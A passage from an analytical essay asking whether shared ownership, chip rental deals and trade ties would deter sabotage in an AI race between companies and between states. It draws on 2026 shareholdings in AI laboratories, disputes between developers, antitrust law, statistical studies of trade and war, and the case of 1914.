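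The history of satellite communications supports his caution. Intelsat was an intergovernmental consortium that built a global satellite network. Member countries held shares, earned a return, and voted roughly in proportion to their investment and use. The Soviet Union and other socialist countries still developed a competing system, Intersputnik, and several other countries launched national or regional alternatives. Shared ownership of one network did not stop countries from wanting others, even though much less was at stake than with superintelligence.

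Bostrom can imagine rivals stepping back if an American company's lead became so large that competing was obviously futile. Realists would expect such a lead to cause the most alarm. A country with no hope of catching up can't use sabotage to advance its own project, but it may have more reason to fear the leader, and an attack might be its only remaining way to slow the leader down. Bostrom suggests adding non-aggression pacts or arms control agreements if rivals need stronger assurances. Those would have to address the military fear that remains even when rivals own shares.

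### Whether racing is in anyone's interest

Goldstein and Salib dispute the premise that each country must try to win. Many Americans took the release of r1 in early 2025 as a reason to race harder. Goldstein and Salib argue that if China really had caught up, both countries had more reason to stop racing.

In one thought experiment, the winner of a ten-mile race gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, with the opponent ten miles away, might sensibly run. If both runners start level and can agree to cancel the race, they should cancel it.

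If the status quo is worth 0, victory 1 and defeat −k, racing is better than a truce only if a country's chance of winning exceeds k/(1 + k). If defeat is four times as bad as victory is good, each country needs a chance above 80%. They cannot both have that, so if both prefer to race, at least one is overconfident. But if defeat is only half as bad as victory is good, the threshold is one third, and two equal rivals would both choose to race. The argument for a truce therefore depends on governments fearing subordination more than they desire dominance.

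Goldstein and Salib consider the objection that AI may have "momentum," meaning that each further step ahead is worth more than the one before. A system 5% better than the rival's might give its owner a 5% advantage, while one 10% better might give it 20%. They reply that evenly matched rivals gain least from an extra step, and that each can cancel the other's investment by matching it. This reply is weaker if one country can advance in secret. A small lead would then be worth pursuing for the larger advantages that followed, even if it brought little at first.

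A truce also needs verification, since each country would like the other to stop while it continues. Goldstein and Salib point to the inspections under New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, though they acknowledge that these broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine. They think verification would be feasible for AI because the most powerful systems will probably need large, conspicuous facilities. Their main proposal is a laboratory that both governments would control equally and that would give both the strongest systems at the same time. Unlike a dividend, the laboratory would directly protect each country's position by sharing the capability that each fears in the other.

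The argument is strongest when the rivals are close. If one country is far ahead, it may prefer to keep racing, and shares in its profits would then have to deter the laggard from sabotage when the laggard's relative loss was largest.

### Evidence that would decide between the two pictures

The most useful evidence would be how long leads last and whether they widen as AI takes over more of AI research. A steadily shrinking gap would support the gradual picture, while a gap that grew with each new generation of models would support the decisive one. DeepSeek's r1 is ambiguous evidence. Goldstein and Salib note that it matched OpenAI's o1, but that OpenAI had already announced a much stronger model, o3. OpenAI also claimed, without publishing evidence, that DeepSeek had made a compressed copy of one of its models. If followers keep up mainly by copying, their position would be less secure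 than their test scores suggest, because a leader could stop releasing its best systems.

A lead in AI also threatens a rival's survival only if it becomes a lead in military power. Exercises could help test whether it does by pitting forces using the newest systems against forces using systems a year older. If the older systems were good enough for defence, a country could tolerate being behind, much as it could tolerate a richer neighbour when war would be destructive.

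Economic evidence would show who receives the gains from AI. If companies everywhere could buy capable AI cheaply, most of the benefit might go to users, and a country without a leading laboratory would lose less ground. If the leading companies kept most of the profit, or reserved their best systems for use at home, the gap in the table above would be a better guide to how far that country would fall behind.

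Governments' choices could help distinguish Powell's view from the idea that states simply want to be ahead. If states care about rank because others might use force against them, a government should accept an ally's larger gain in AI more readily than an enemy's, and worry more about military uses of AI than about entertainment uses. A ban on a rival's investment would be weaker evidence, since governments also restrict foreign ownership to please domestic companies.

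## Shared owners and shared suppliers among AI companies

The largest American AI companies already own parts of their competitors, rent them chips and resell their products. They made these deals to earn money and win customers, not to prevent sabotage, but the deals show how large such stakes are in practice. Disputes since 2025 also offer some evidence of whether commercial ties restrain rivals.

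### Shareholdings in late 2026

The largest disclosed stakes in a publicly listed AI laboratory are in Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and joined the Nasdaq in November 2026. According to its final prospectus, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company after the listing and Google 13.4%, worth about $161 billion and $147 billion at the offer price (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). Both companies also sell models that compete with Claude.

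These shares carry no votes. Anthropic's seven founders jointly own a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Amazon has no board seat or observer at board meetings, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*. The stakes are therefore nearly passive, although Amazon and Google learn a lot about Anthropic as its suppliers.

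Amazon also holds notes that it could convert into more shares. Converting all of them would raise its stake to 23.6%, but a cap limits when it can convert them, and Amazon chose not to waive that cap for the listing.

Microsoft has the largest percentage stake in a rival. It owned about 27% of OpenAI after a restructuring in October 2025, 25% in June 2026 and 24% in September, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). Microsoft gave up its control over OpenAI in that restructuring, which left the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation with the power to appoint the board.

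Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, invests in its own customers. *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that Nvidia and Google each committed $10 billion to a $26 billion sale of non-voting Anthropic shares alongside the public offering. Nvidia's purchase was about 0.9% of the company. Microsoft bought shares in the same sale and now has a financial interest in two competing laboratories.

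Gulf governments have also invested in rival AI companies. By the end of 2025, Abu Dhabi's investment company MGX had invested in OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund had invested in xAI and Anthropic. Qatar's stake in Anthropic is presumably below 5%, since Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* lists Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, as the only disclosed significant shareholders.

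### Renting chips from a competitor

A company that sells to a rival also has a financial interest in that rival's success. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter that ended in September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue.

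SpaceX has competed with these laboratories since February 2026, when it absorbed xAI and its Grok models, and it also rents chips to some of them. Reflection AI, a smaller developer, agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month through 2029 (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*). Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats a report that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month.

These sales may restrain the supplier less than their size suggests. Anthropic must pay Google and Amazon an agreed minimum whether or not it uses the chips. If Anthropic lost half its customers to sabotage, Google would still receive that minimum unless Anthropic could no longer pay. A supplier that lost a customer could rent the chips to someone else, as long as demand for compute stayed high. Amazon would find that harder with its Rainier data centre campus, which it dedicated to training and running Anthropic's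 models.

Renting also gives the supplier a way to harm its customer. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that cloud providers may put their own needs first, or those of "competitors in which they have invested", and may use what they learn about Anthropic to improve competing products. A provider could deliver chips late and blame a shortage, which Anthropic would struggle to disprove. Anthropic can cancel its Amazon contract only if Amazon commits a material breach. It also relies on the cloud companies to reach buyers, since sales through their marketplaces made up about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

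### What the stakes do to the incentive

In the firm version of the payoff model, an attacker that owns a share s of its victim bears that share of the victim's loss, so it loses money overall if the victim loses more than 1/s dollars for every dollar the attacker gains.

| Owner | Part-owned company | Share | Votes | Victim's loss per $1 gained at which an attack stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
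| Microsoft | OpenAI | 24% | No control since October 2025 | $4.17 |
| Amazon | Anthropic | 14.6% | None | $6.85 |
| Amazon, if it converted all its notes | Anthropic | 23.6% | None | $4.24 |
| Google | Anthropic | 13.4% | None | $7.46 |
| Nvidia, from the November sale alone | Anthropic | 0.9% | None | About $110 |

In the earlier example, five remaining competitors split the victim's lost profit equally, so the victim loses $5 for each $1 that the attacker gains. Microsoft's stake would make it unprofitable for Microsoft to attack OpenAI, but Google's and Amazon's current stakes in Anthropic are too small to have the same effect. If half of the lost profit disappeared because some customers stopped using AI, the victim would lose $10 for each $1 that the attacker gained. All three stakes would then be large enough to make an attack unprofitable.

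An owner's loss from sabotaging a rival can be small relative to its total value. If an attack halved Anthropic's share price, Google would lose about $74 billion. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* puts Alphabet's market value at $3.49 trillion shortly before the listing, so the loss would be about 2% of that. It would not deter an executive who thought that winning the AI race would add much more than 2% to Alphabet's value. Criminal penalties would probably be a stronger deterrent.

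An investor that owns shares in two rivals can still gain when one of them is harmed. Microsoft owns less than 5% of Anthropic. Even at 5%, Microsoft would profit from damage to Anthropic if OpenAI captured more than about 21% of what Anthropic lost, not counting Microsoft's own sales to both companies.

An investor could also sell its shares before an attack. Amazon must keep its Anthropic shares for six months to a year after the listing. After that it can sell them, and they become ordinary voting stock once sold. But Amazon would find it hard to sell $161 billion of shares unnoticed.

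Almost all of this restraint works in one direction, because the cloud companies have large stakes in the laboratories, which have no comparable stakes in return. In the racing model, the risk of disaster fell by half because both sides exchanged shares. OpenAI and SpaceX share an investor, MGX, which bought stakes in both OpenAI and xAI, but neither has a disclosed stake in the other. None of the holdings above links an American developer to a Chinese one.

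### Disputes between developers

The best-documented recent dispute concerns Cursor, a coding program that uses models from several developers. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models on 12 November. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI wrote that it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI's contract with Cursor allowed it to cancel for a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided for, but withheld future models.

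OpenAI then let the deadline pass without cutting access, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). The program, which SpaceX has renamed Grok Build, keeps OpenAI's models and gains its most advanced ones, with stronger protections on how SpaceX can use them and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms.

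OpenAI attributed the new agreement partly to technical progress. Clubic relays guesses from the news site TechCrunch about other reasons. OpenAI may have wanted revenue from a popular program before selling its own shares to the public, while SpaceX may have wanted to protect a product that had cost it $60 billion and to rent data centres to OpenAI. If these guesses are right, the companies' shared commercial interests made the threat expensive to carry out, though they did not prevent OpenAI from making it. Another explanation is that OpenAI used the threat to win better terms, in which case supplying a rival gave OpenAI leverage as much as it restrained it.

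Anthropic had similarly blocked Windsurf, another coding company, from using Claude in June 2025 after reports that OpenAI would buy it. That purchase fell through. Both disputes began when a rival bought, or planned to buy, a previously independent customer. Both involved refusals to supply, which are not sabotage if the contract allows them.

Rivals have also fought in court despite trading with each other. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later left, sued it for $150 billion, claiming it had abandoned its nonprofit mission. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that a federal jury rejected the case because he had sued too late. The jury decided in May 2026, and OpenAI and SpaceX still signed their new agreement less than seven months later.

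Copying is harder to detect. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the answers of another company's model, which can be much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. Musk's admission concerned xAI's distillation of OpenAI's models. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who violated its terms. On revenue of $33 billion in the first nine months, that would be roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Mint's article, originally from Barron's, suggests that these customers probably include other laboratories training on Claude's answers. Commercial access made this possible rather than preventing it. Still, a company that relies on copying has a selfish reason not to destroy the laboratory it copies, because it would lose its source of better answers.

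These cases are weak evidence on whether shareholdings prevent sabotage. The companies involved had commercial ties but no large shareholdings in each other, and the hostile acts were cancellations, lawsuits and breaches of terms. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have kept working with the laboratories they part-own, but companies tend to invest in partners they already expect to get along with. OpenAI and SpaceX have apparently avoided sabotage without owning shares in each other, so the law may be enough to explain the others' restraint too.

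### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI went further than any of these deals. It promised that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. This was meant to avoid a final race without time for safety precautions. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports this reasoning, because a team that shares its rival's aims has less to gain from skimping on safety.

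Under the promise, OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival was close enough to success and safe enough to deserve help. No rival is a party to the promise, so rivals probably could not enforce it. OpenAI has not publicly invoked it, and OpenAI's dispute with SpaceX shows how easily one developer can conclude that another is untrustworthy.

OpenAI's later contracts have also made it more expensive to keep its charter's promise to stop competing and help a rival. In October 2025, it agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, and it must share revenue with Microsoft until 2030, up to a limit. It would still need to earn money to meet those obligations after it stopped competing. Investors who bought shares in a public offering would presumably object too. A rival would be unwise to count on OpenAI's help, whatever the charter's formal standing.

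### What airline fares suggest about common owners

Economists have studied whether companies compete less when the same investors own them. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu (2018) examined American airlines in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*. Airlines suit this question because each route is a separate market and large investment funds own shares in several carriers.

Economists usually measure concentration by adding up the squares of companies' market shares. A route split evenly between two airlines scores 50² + 50² = 5,000, and a monopoly scores 10,000. Azar and colleagues used a modified index that adds a term for each airline and each of its rivals. The term multiplies their market shares by the weight that the airline's managers would give the rival's profits if they acted for their own shareholders. On the evenly split route, the extra terms total 0 if the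 airlines have no owners in common and 5,000 if the same investors own identical portions of both, which gives the route the same score as a monopoly.

"Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership" compared fares on the same airline routes as the overlap among competing airlines' shareholders changed, and found higher fares where it increased. The paper also used BlackRock's 2009 purchase of Barclays Global Investors, a merger of two fund managers that changed airline ownership for reasons unrelated to air travel. Fares again rose more on the routes where the merger would have increased the overlap.

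Critics have focused on the extra term, which depends on market shares as well as ownership. Airlines' market shares change with demand and costs, which also affect fares. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone (2022) reexamined the evidence and attributed the association to market shares, not common owners. It is also unclear how a fund that owns a few percent of an airline would get the airline's managers to raise fares. This is part of what O'Brien meant by calling the link between ownership and control unsettled.

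If the original finding is right, it gives some support to the idea that common owners discourage sabotage. Price wars and sabotage both tend to reduce the companies' combined profits, so managers who served common owners would avoid both. But airlines set fares constantly, so a weak influence can show up as many small adjustments. Sabotage is a rare and secret decision, and anyone prepared to commit a crime for their employer is unlikely to consider the interests of index funds that also own shares in its rivals.

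The evidence from AI companies is thinner still. *IPO Anthropic обнажило финансовую зависимость технологических гигантов друг от друга* (2026), a Russian news article on the writer Lee Hepner's analysis of the financial ties around Anthropic, concludes that these ties may weaken price competition but do not prove that the companies deliberately avoid competing. Hepner mainly argues that the ties could spread one company's troubles through the whole industry. If investors reacted to an attack on one AI company by selling shares in all of them, the attacker would lose money even if it owned no part of its victim.

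### The antitrust objection

American competition law could limit the use of shareholdings to restrain rivals. Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits share purchases that may substantially lessen competition, though it exempts purchases made solely for investment. Section 8 restricts a person or company from being represented on the boards of competing companies. Buying non-voting shares without a board seat reduces the legal risk but still gives the owner less reason to compete hard with the company it has invested in.

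As chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, Lina Khan opened an inquiry into partnerships between cloud companies and AI laboratories. In a January 2025 report, FTC staff examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They warned that such deals could restrict other companies' access to compute and skilled engineers, make it harder for laboratories to change suppliers, and give cloud companies sensitive information about the laboratories. The staff did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. Google has since invested another $10 billion in Anthropic. In November 2026, Khan said the stakes created "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about.

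The payoff rule suggests that regulators could tolerate small stakes without losing much competition. Google's 13.4% stake in Anthropic discourages only actions that cost Anthropic more than $7.46 for each dollar Google gains. Winning a customer with a better product usually costs the loser about as much as the winner gains, so Google would still profit from doing so. Sabotage is more likely to exceed that ratio because it can destroy far more value than the attacker captures. Forcing Google to sell its shares would remove this deterrent along with the conflict of interest.

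Larger ownership stakes in rivals are harder to reconcile with competition law. In the racing model, exchanging shares reduced the risk of disaster by making both sides less eager to win. Advocates of a slower race would welcome that, but a competition authority could treat it as the harm the law is meant to prevent.

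## Does trade and investment between countries prevent war? The statistical evidence

Amazon's stake in Anthropic ties one American company to another, so it shows little about how a government would treat a foreign rival. The closest evidence about governments comes from ordinary trade and investment. Since the 1970s, political scientists and economists have compared many countries to see whether those with closer economic ties fight less. They have studied military threats and wars rather than sabotage, and trade far more than ownership, but their results give some idea of how much an economic tie can restrain a government.

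### From Montesquieu to the coal and steel community

Montesquieu argued in 1748 that two nations that trade come to depend on each other, because one has an interest in buying and the other in selling. He also thought that "movable wealth" restrained rulers, since merchants could send it abroad without leaving a trace. Kant listed commerce among the conditions for lasting peace, along with republican government and a league of nations. The British writer Norman Angell argued in *The Great Illusion* that conquest was no longer profitable, because modern wealth rested on credit and trade that an invader would disrupt. His book appeared a few years before close trading partners went to war with each other in 1914.

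After the Second World War, the French foreign minister Robert Schuman proposed putting French and German coal and steel under a common authority. Ito (2025) observes in *Trade and War, Revisited* that war between the two countries has been unimaginable since then. Schuman's plan was closer to a jointly owned data centre than to ordinary trade, because it covered industries that both countries would have needed to fight each other. But France and West Germany also became allies against the Soviet Union, so their long peace does not show how much the shared industries contributed.

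### Lost trade as a deterrent

In the simplest version of the theory, war interrupts trade, so countries that trade more have more to lose by fighting. In the model in *Make Trade Not War?* (Martin, Mayer and Thoenig, 2008), trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, but trade with other countries makes it more likely, because each can then replace the other as a trading partner more easily. An investor who owns shares in every leading AI company is in a similar position to a country with many trading partners.

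Gartzke, Li and Boehmer (2001), in *Investing in the Peace*, object that a government can exploit its opponent's fear of losing trade. Suppose countries A and B are disputing $100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, which would cost A $20 and B between $0 and $40. Only B knows its exact cost. A makes one offer, and B accepts it or fights. In their illustration, A offers $30, and B fights if war would cost it less than $20. If peace also preserves trade worth $10 to each side, A knows that B has more to lose and offers only $20, so B fights in the same cases as before.

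This illustration leaves out A's own interest in the trade. If A makes the offer with the highest expected payoff, it offers $40 without the trade and runs a 25% risk of war. If both sides benefit from the trade, A still offers $40, and the risk falls to zero. If only B benefits, A lowers its offer to $35, and the risk falls only to 12.5%. One-sided dependence therefore invites tougher demands, which cancel part of the reduction in risk. A country that owned shares in a rival's AI project, while the rival had no such stake in its project, should expect the rival to demand more of it.

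### Investors' reactions as a signal

Gartzke and colleagues think that economic ties prevent war mainly by helping governments show how determined they are. In their account, countries fight largely because each has private information about its strength and resolve, along with a reason to bluff. Deliberately damaging a valuable tie is better evidence of resolve than a threat alone. In the example, B could cancel the trade before A makes its offer. If B were ready to fight, it would expect to lose the trade anyway, so it would lose little by cancelling, whereas a bluffing B would want to keep the $10. If B cancelled, A could conclude that it was serious and offer it more, avoiding the war.

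Capital suits this purpose because investors react quickly to political danger. They withdraw their money or demand higher returns, so raising tensions is expensive for a government that relies on foreign capital, even without a war.

Two cases illustrate the argument. In 1911, France sent troops to the Moroccan city of Fez, and Germany demanded compensation. When war seemed close, France and Britain began withdrawing funds from German banks, which caused a financial crisis and threatened Germany's currency. Germany gave way in November. In 1956, after British and French forces attacked Egypt over the Suez Canal, the United States began selling pounds and threatened to block Britain's access to its reserves at the International Monetary Fund. Britain ordered a ceasefire the next day.

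Both cases could equally be examples of coercion. Germany and Britain may have backed down because they could not afford the losses, regardless of what they had learned about their opponents' resolve. Britain was also an ally of the United States, and Germany was at war with France and Britain three years after backing down.

The owner of shares in a rival's AI company could send a similar signal by selling them publicly as a warning before doing anything worse. Shares locked in a trust might deter sabotage because their owner would share the loss, but the owner would not be free to sell them as a warning.

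### Expected trade

Copeland (2015), in *Economic Interdependence and War*, argues that the effect of trade on war depends on the trade that leaders expect in future. Leaders who expect trade to continue have a reason to keep the peace, because it strengthens their country over time. Leaders who expect to lose access to raw materials and markets have more reason to start a crisis to protect their interests. Snyder (2015), in *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*, reviews the theory as an answer to an old disagreement between liberals, who say that interdependence promotes peace by giving countries more to lose from war, and realists, who say that countries afraid of dependence may seize what they need.

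The theory applies more directly to chips than to shares. A country that expects to lose its supply of chips has a reason to act before the supply stops, because the loss would reduce its ability to build AI. If it instead expects to lose its shares in a rival's company, it would lose money but none of its own capability. As in the payoff model, the shares would no longer deter it from attacking, but it would have no new reason to attack.

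### What the main studies found

In most of these studies, each observation is a pair of countries in a given year. The studies record whether the pair had a militarized dispute, which can range from a threat of force to a war, and estimate how the chance of a dispute varies with trade after accounting for factors such as distance, alliances and type of government.

John Oneal and Bruce Russett led the research that made the strongest case that trade prevents war. They measured dependence as trade between two countries divided by national income, and used the figure for the less dependent country, which presumably has less to lose. They found that countries that traded more had fewer disputes, and that among neighbours trade reduced conflict more than democracy, economic growth or alliances did. *Causes of Peace* (Oneal and Russett, 2001) extended the period studied to 1885–1992. But *Economic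 Interdependence* (Barbieri, 1996) measured each country's trade with the other as a share of its total trade, and found that countries with closer trade ties had more conflict.

| Study | Data | Measure of the tie | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oneal and Russett's approach, as re-run by Gartzke and colleagues | 20,990 pair-years, 1951–85, neighbours and pairs with a major power | Trade as a share of income, for the less dependent country | Trade reduced disputes, but too weakly to rule out chance |
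| Gartzke and colleagues | 2,133 pair-years from the same period | Foreign investment and openness to capital, for the country with less of each | For neighbours, a yearly dispute risk of 1.05% fell to 0.28% when both measures rose by one standard deviation |
| Martin and colleagues | 223,788 pair-years, 1950–2000 | Imports from each other and from everyone else, four years earlier | Trade with each other lowered the risk and trade with others raised it |
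| Ito | 534,459 observations, 1976–2014 | Value of trade between the two | Doubling trade lowered the yearly risk by about 0.03 percentage points between democracies |

In the re-run in the first row, Gartzke and colleagues left out two of the original variables, added a correction for how long each pair of countries had been at peace, and counted only the year in which a dispute began.

Martin and colleagues also estimated the combined effect of three decades of globalization, which increased both kinds of trade. They found that it raised the chance of conflict by around 20% for countries less than 1,000 km apart and made very little difference for more distant countries.

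### Why the results disagree

Conflict also reduces trade. Martin and colleagues estimate that a military dispute cuts trade between the two countries by more than 35% in the same year, and that trade takes about 17 years to return to normal. Companies may also avoid countries that they expect their own government to fight. Either effect would make peaceful countries trade more even if trade did nothing to keep them at peace.

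Researchers try to deal with this by using trade figures from earlier years, or by comparing each pair of countries only with itself at other times. Martin and colleagues did both, and found that under the second method the benefit of trade between the two countries was no longer statistically detectable, while the harm from trade with others remained. They warn that poor trade statistics for countries in conflict could hide some of the benefit, especially under this method.

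They also used instrumental variables, which are factors that affect trade but have no other connection with conflict, such as the lower tariffs that rich countries offer to poor ones. Ito ran their code and found that the tariff variable sometimes took values such as 5 or 8, when it should have been only 0, 1 or 2. After he corrected it, the results were statistically insignificant, and some were in the wrong direction. He also could not reproduce their results using trade from four years earlier, though his data covered a different period. He got their predicted results only with trade from the same year, which gives the least protection against reverse causation.

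The choice of measure matters too. Suppose a country has an income of 100 and total trade of 2, half of it with one neighbour. That neighbour accounts for 50% of its trade but only 1% of its income, so the country looks very dependent by Barbieri's kind of measure and hardly dependent by Oneal and Russett's. A measure that ignores the rest of a country's trade can also mislead, because a country with many other partners can more easily replace a lost one. Some later researchers therefore multiply trade between two countries by an index of how concentrated a country's trade is. Using a version of this measure, Ito again found that dependence reduced disputes, but less so for authoritarian governments.

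Which countries are studied can also change the result. Oneal and Russett reported that trade was linked to more conflict only among pairs of countries that were not neighbours and did not include a major power, and so had little opportunity to fight. Martin and colleagues add that Barbieri did not control for distance. Nearby countries trade more and fight more, so leaving distance out can make trade appear to increase conflict.

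Researchers also disagree about what to count as a dispute. An earlier study by Russett, Oneal and a colleague counted 947 pair-years in which countries were involved in disputes, while Gartzke and colleagues counted 622 in which a dispute began. Some of the extra pair-years were later years of the same dispute. The rest were coding errors, such as treating Thailand and the Soviet Union as opponents from 1964 to 1975 over the Vietnam War, although they were not involved at the same time. Wars are rare in all these data. Only 90 of the 1,178 disputes that Ito lists for 1976–2014 became wars, so the results mostly concern threats, shows of force and smaller clashes.

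Ito's study is the most useful recent re-test because it separates countries by type of government and records who took action against whom, though it is a discussion paper rather than a journal article. He calls the effect of trade "not large". His coefficient implies that doubling trade between two democracies would lower their yearly chance of a dispute by about 0.03 percentage points, roughly 8% of the 0.44% average across all pairs. The reduction is about a quarter as large between a democracy and an authoritarian state. He found no reliable effect between two authoritarian states.

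Ito's explanation is that voters can punish a democratic government for fighting an important trading partner, while authoritarian rulers have little reason to fear elections. His data don't test this directly, and pairs of democracies differ from other pairs in many ways.

### Investment and share ownership

Foreign investment resembles cross-ownership more closely than trade does, because an investor loses wealth when the other country suffers. Gartzke and colleagues measured foreign direct investment (such as building a factory abroad or buying a lasting interest in a foreign company) as a share of the economy, and how few restrictions a government placed on payments and movements of capital. Neighbouring countries that scored one standard deviation above average on both measures had about a quarter of the average dispute risk, a much larger difference than most of the trade studies report.

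There are several reasons to be cautious about that figure. Full data existed for only about a tenth of the original observations, and the countries that published such data may have been unusually open and peaceful. The study also measured each country's total foreign investment rather than what the two countries had invested in each other, so two rivals could score highly even if all their investment came from third countries. This measure fits the signalling account, in which any investor's flight can hurt a government, but it does not test whether owning part of a rival makes a country reluctant to harm it.

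Countries that fixed the value of their currency to another country's, a form of one-sided financial dependence, had more disputes with that country in several versions of the analysis. Gartzke and colleagues suspect that old colonial ties and resentment explain this, rather than the fixed exchange rate.

Gartzke (2007), in *The Capitalist Peace*, argued that economic development, free markets and similar foreign-policy interests explain the peace that others credit to democracy. Later tests in *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace* support this only slightly. Among the factors covered, only financial openness could have accounted for the apparent effect of democracy, and only for disputes in the 1980s under one definition of democracy. Open capital markets may still reduce conflict, but they probably do not replace democracy as an explanation.

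Ito cites a 2010 study by Bussmann, who found that foreign direct investment lowered the risk of a deadly dispute. Like Ito, she lacked figures for investment between particular pairs of countries. Ito wanted to include them, but they were missing for authoritarian countries such as China and Russia.

Evidence on shares is scarcer still. A passive stake in an AI company would normally count as portfolio investment, which covers shares and bonds held without influence over the business. Gartzke and colleagues wanted to include portfolio investment but found too little data. They also mention an older study by Mark Gasiorowski that found short-term capital flows increased conflict while trade reduced it. If that result applies to shares that investors can sell quickly, some forms of cross-ownership might cause friction.

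### Two great powers in a technology race

Overall, the trade studies suggest that economic ties between the United States and China would reduce the risk of open conflict only slightly. By Ito's estimate, doubling trade between a democracy and an authoritarian state would prevent about one dispute every 12,000 years. That is an average over many pairs of countries with little reason to fight, so the effect could be larger for two rivals with frequent disputes.

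Martin and colleagues' findings are of limited use for the United States and China because the two countries are so far apart. In the version of their analysis with the most controls, trade between two countries no longer helps prevent conflict once they are about 500 km apart, and Washington and Beijing are roughly 11,000 km apart. They chose distance because most disputes concern borders, ethnic minorities or religion. A contest over AI has little to do with distance, so the studies may have measured a different kind of dispute.

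Gartzke and colleagues accept that the prospect of losing an economic tie can directly deter a government when the loss would be greater than everything it could gain, but they expect this mainly in minor disputes, and a race to superintelligence would not be minor.

Most of these studies count only disputes that involve military force or the threat of it, so a hack that secretly corrupted an AI model would not normally appear in their data. The signalling theory implies that countries with close ties might replace military threats with other kinds of pressure. Gartzke and Dong-Joon Jo found some evidence of this. In their study, pairs of liberal countries had fewer militarized conflicts but more non-military ones. Economic ties could therefore make war less likely but leave sabotage as common as before or make it more common.

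Nuclear weapons alone may also be enough to prevent war between the United States and China, in which case the statistics cannot show how much trade contributes. Copeland's theory is more useful here because it concerns great powers and predicts when ties become dangerous, but most of the support for it comes from historical cases. It implies that export bans announced years in advance could be more provocative than sudden ones, since they give the other side time to act while it is still being supplied.

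## 1914: close trading partners that went to war

Most of the statistics on whether trade makes war less likely cover the years after 1950, when the great powers fought no war as large as the one that began in 1914. Before that war, Britain, Germany, France and Russia traded heavily, lent each other money and owned parts of each other's industries.

### How much the powers had at stake

Just before the war, exports and imports together equalled 38% of national income in Germany, 52% in Britain and 54% in France, according to figures quoted in *Trading on Preconceptions* (Gartzke and Lupu, 2012). Gartzke and Lupu also calculate the share of each country's 1913 trade that was with each of the others.

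| Countries | Share of the first country's trade | Share of the second country's trade |
|---|---|---|
| Britain and Germany | 10% | 12% |
| France and Germany | 12% | 7% |
| Britain and France | 7% | 14% |
| Germany and Russia | 14% | 45% |
| Britain and Russia | 5% | 19% |
| Germany and Austria-Hungary | 9% | 37% |
| Austria-Hungary and Russia | 4% | 3% |

These figures imply that trade between Britain and Germany was worth about 5% of national income in each country. Russia did almost half its trade with Germany before the two went to war.

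Ownership and credit also crossed borders. German investors financed iron mines in the French district of Longwy-Briey. Engelsberg Ideas' *Did globalisation cause the First World War?*, a review of William Mulligan's book *The Fraying Bonds of Peace*, reports that six German factories in Russia made 80% of the chemicals produced there. French lenders supplied short-term loans to Berlin, and London underwriters insured much of Germany's merchant fleet. Representatives of Lloyd's, the London insurance market, told a government committee before the war that they would pay German owners for ships the Royal Navy sank.

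Norman Angell argued in *The Great Illusion* that conquest no longer profited the conqueror. If a German army looted the Bank of England, he argued, the panic would spread to Berlin and cost German business far more than the gold was worth. He wrote the book because he thought many people still believed that conquest was profitable. Many people remember him as saying that economic ties had made war impossible, but he did not claim that.

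The war showed that high costs might not stop a government, though it did not disprove Angell's claim about those costs. Perhaps leaders misjudged the costs, as Angell had feared. The Conversation's *Four things we get wrong about World War I* argues instead that they did not stumble into war, but had considered and discounted some of the consequences. Better information about losses would help only if leaders had misjudged them.

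### Security fears

Realists think governments cared more about security than about trade. The last days of the July 1914 crisis fit this view. Germany planned to defeat France before Russia could finish mobilizing its army. Once Russia began to mobilize, each day of waiting made that plan less likely to work. Trade worth a few percent of national income could not deter a government that expected to lose the war if it waited.

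The weakness of this explanation is that the powers had feared each other for decades without fighting. France wanted to recover the territory that Germany had taken in 1871, and each country kept detailed plans for invading the other. So realists need to show that something had changed by 1914. The change may have been Russia's rearmament, which worried German generals. Gartzke and Lupu reply that Germany was itself a rising power, which gave it less reason than a declining one to fight early.

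### Whether the crisis tested interdependence

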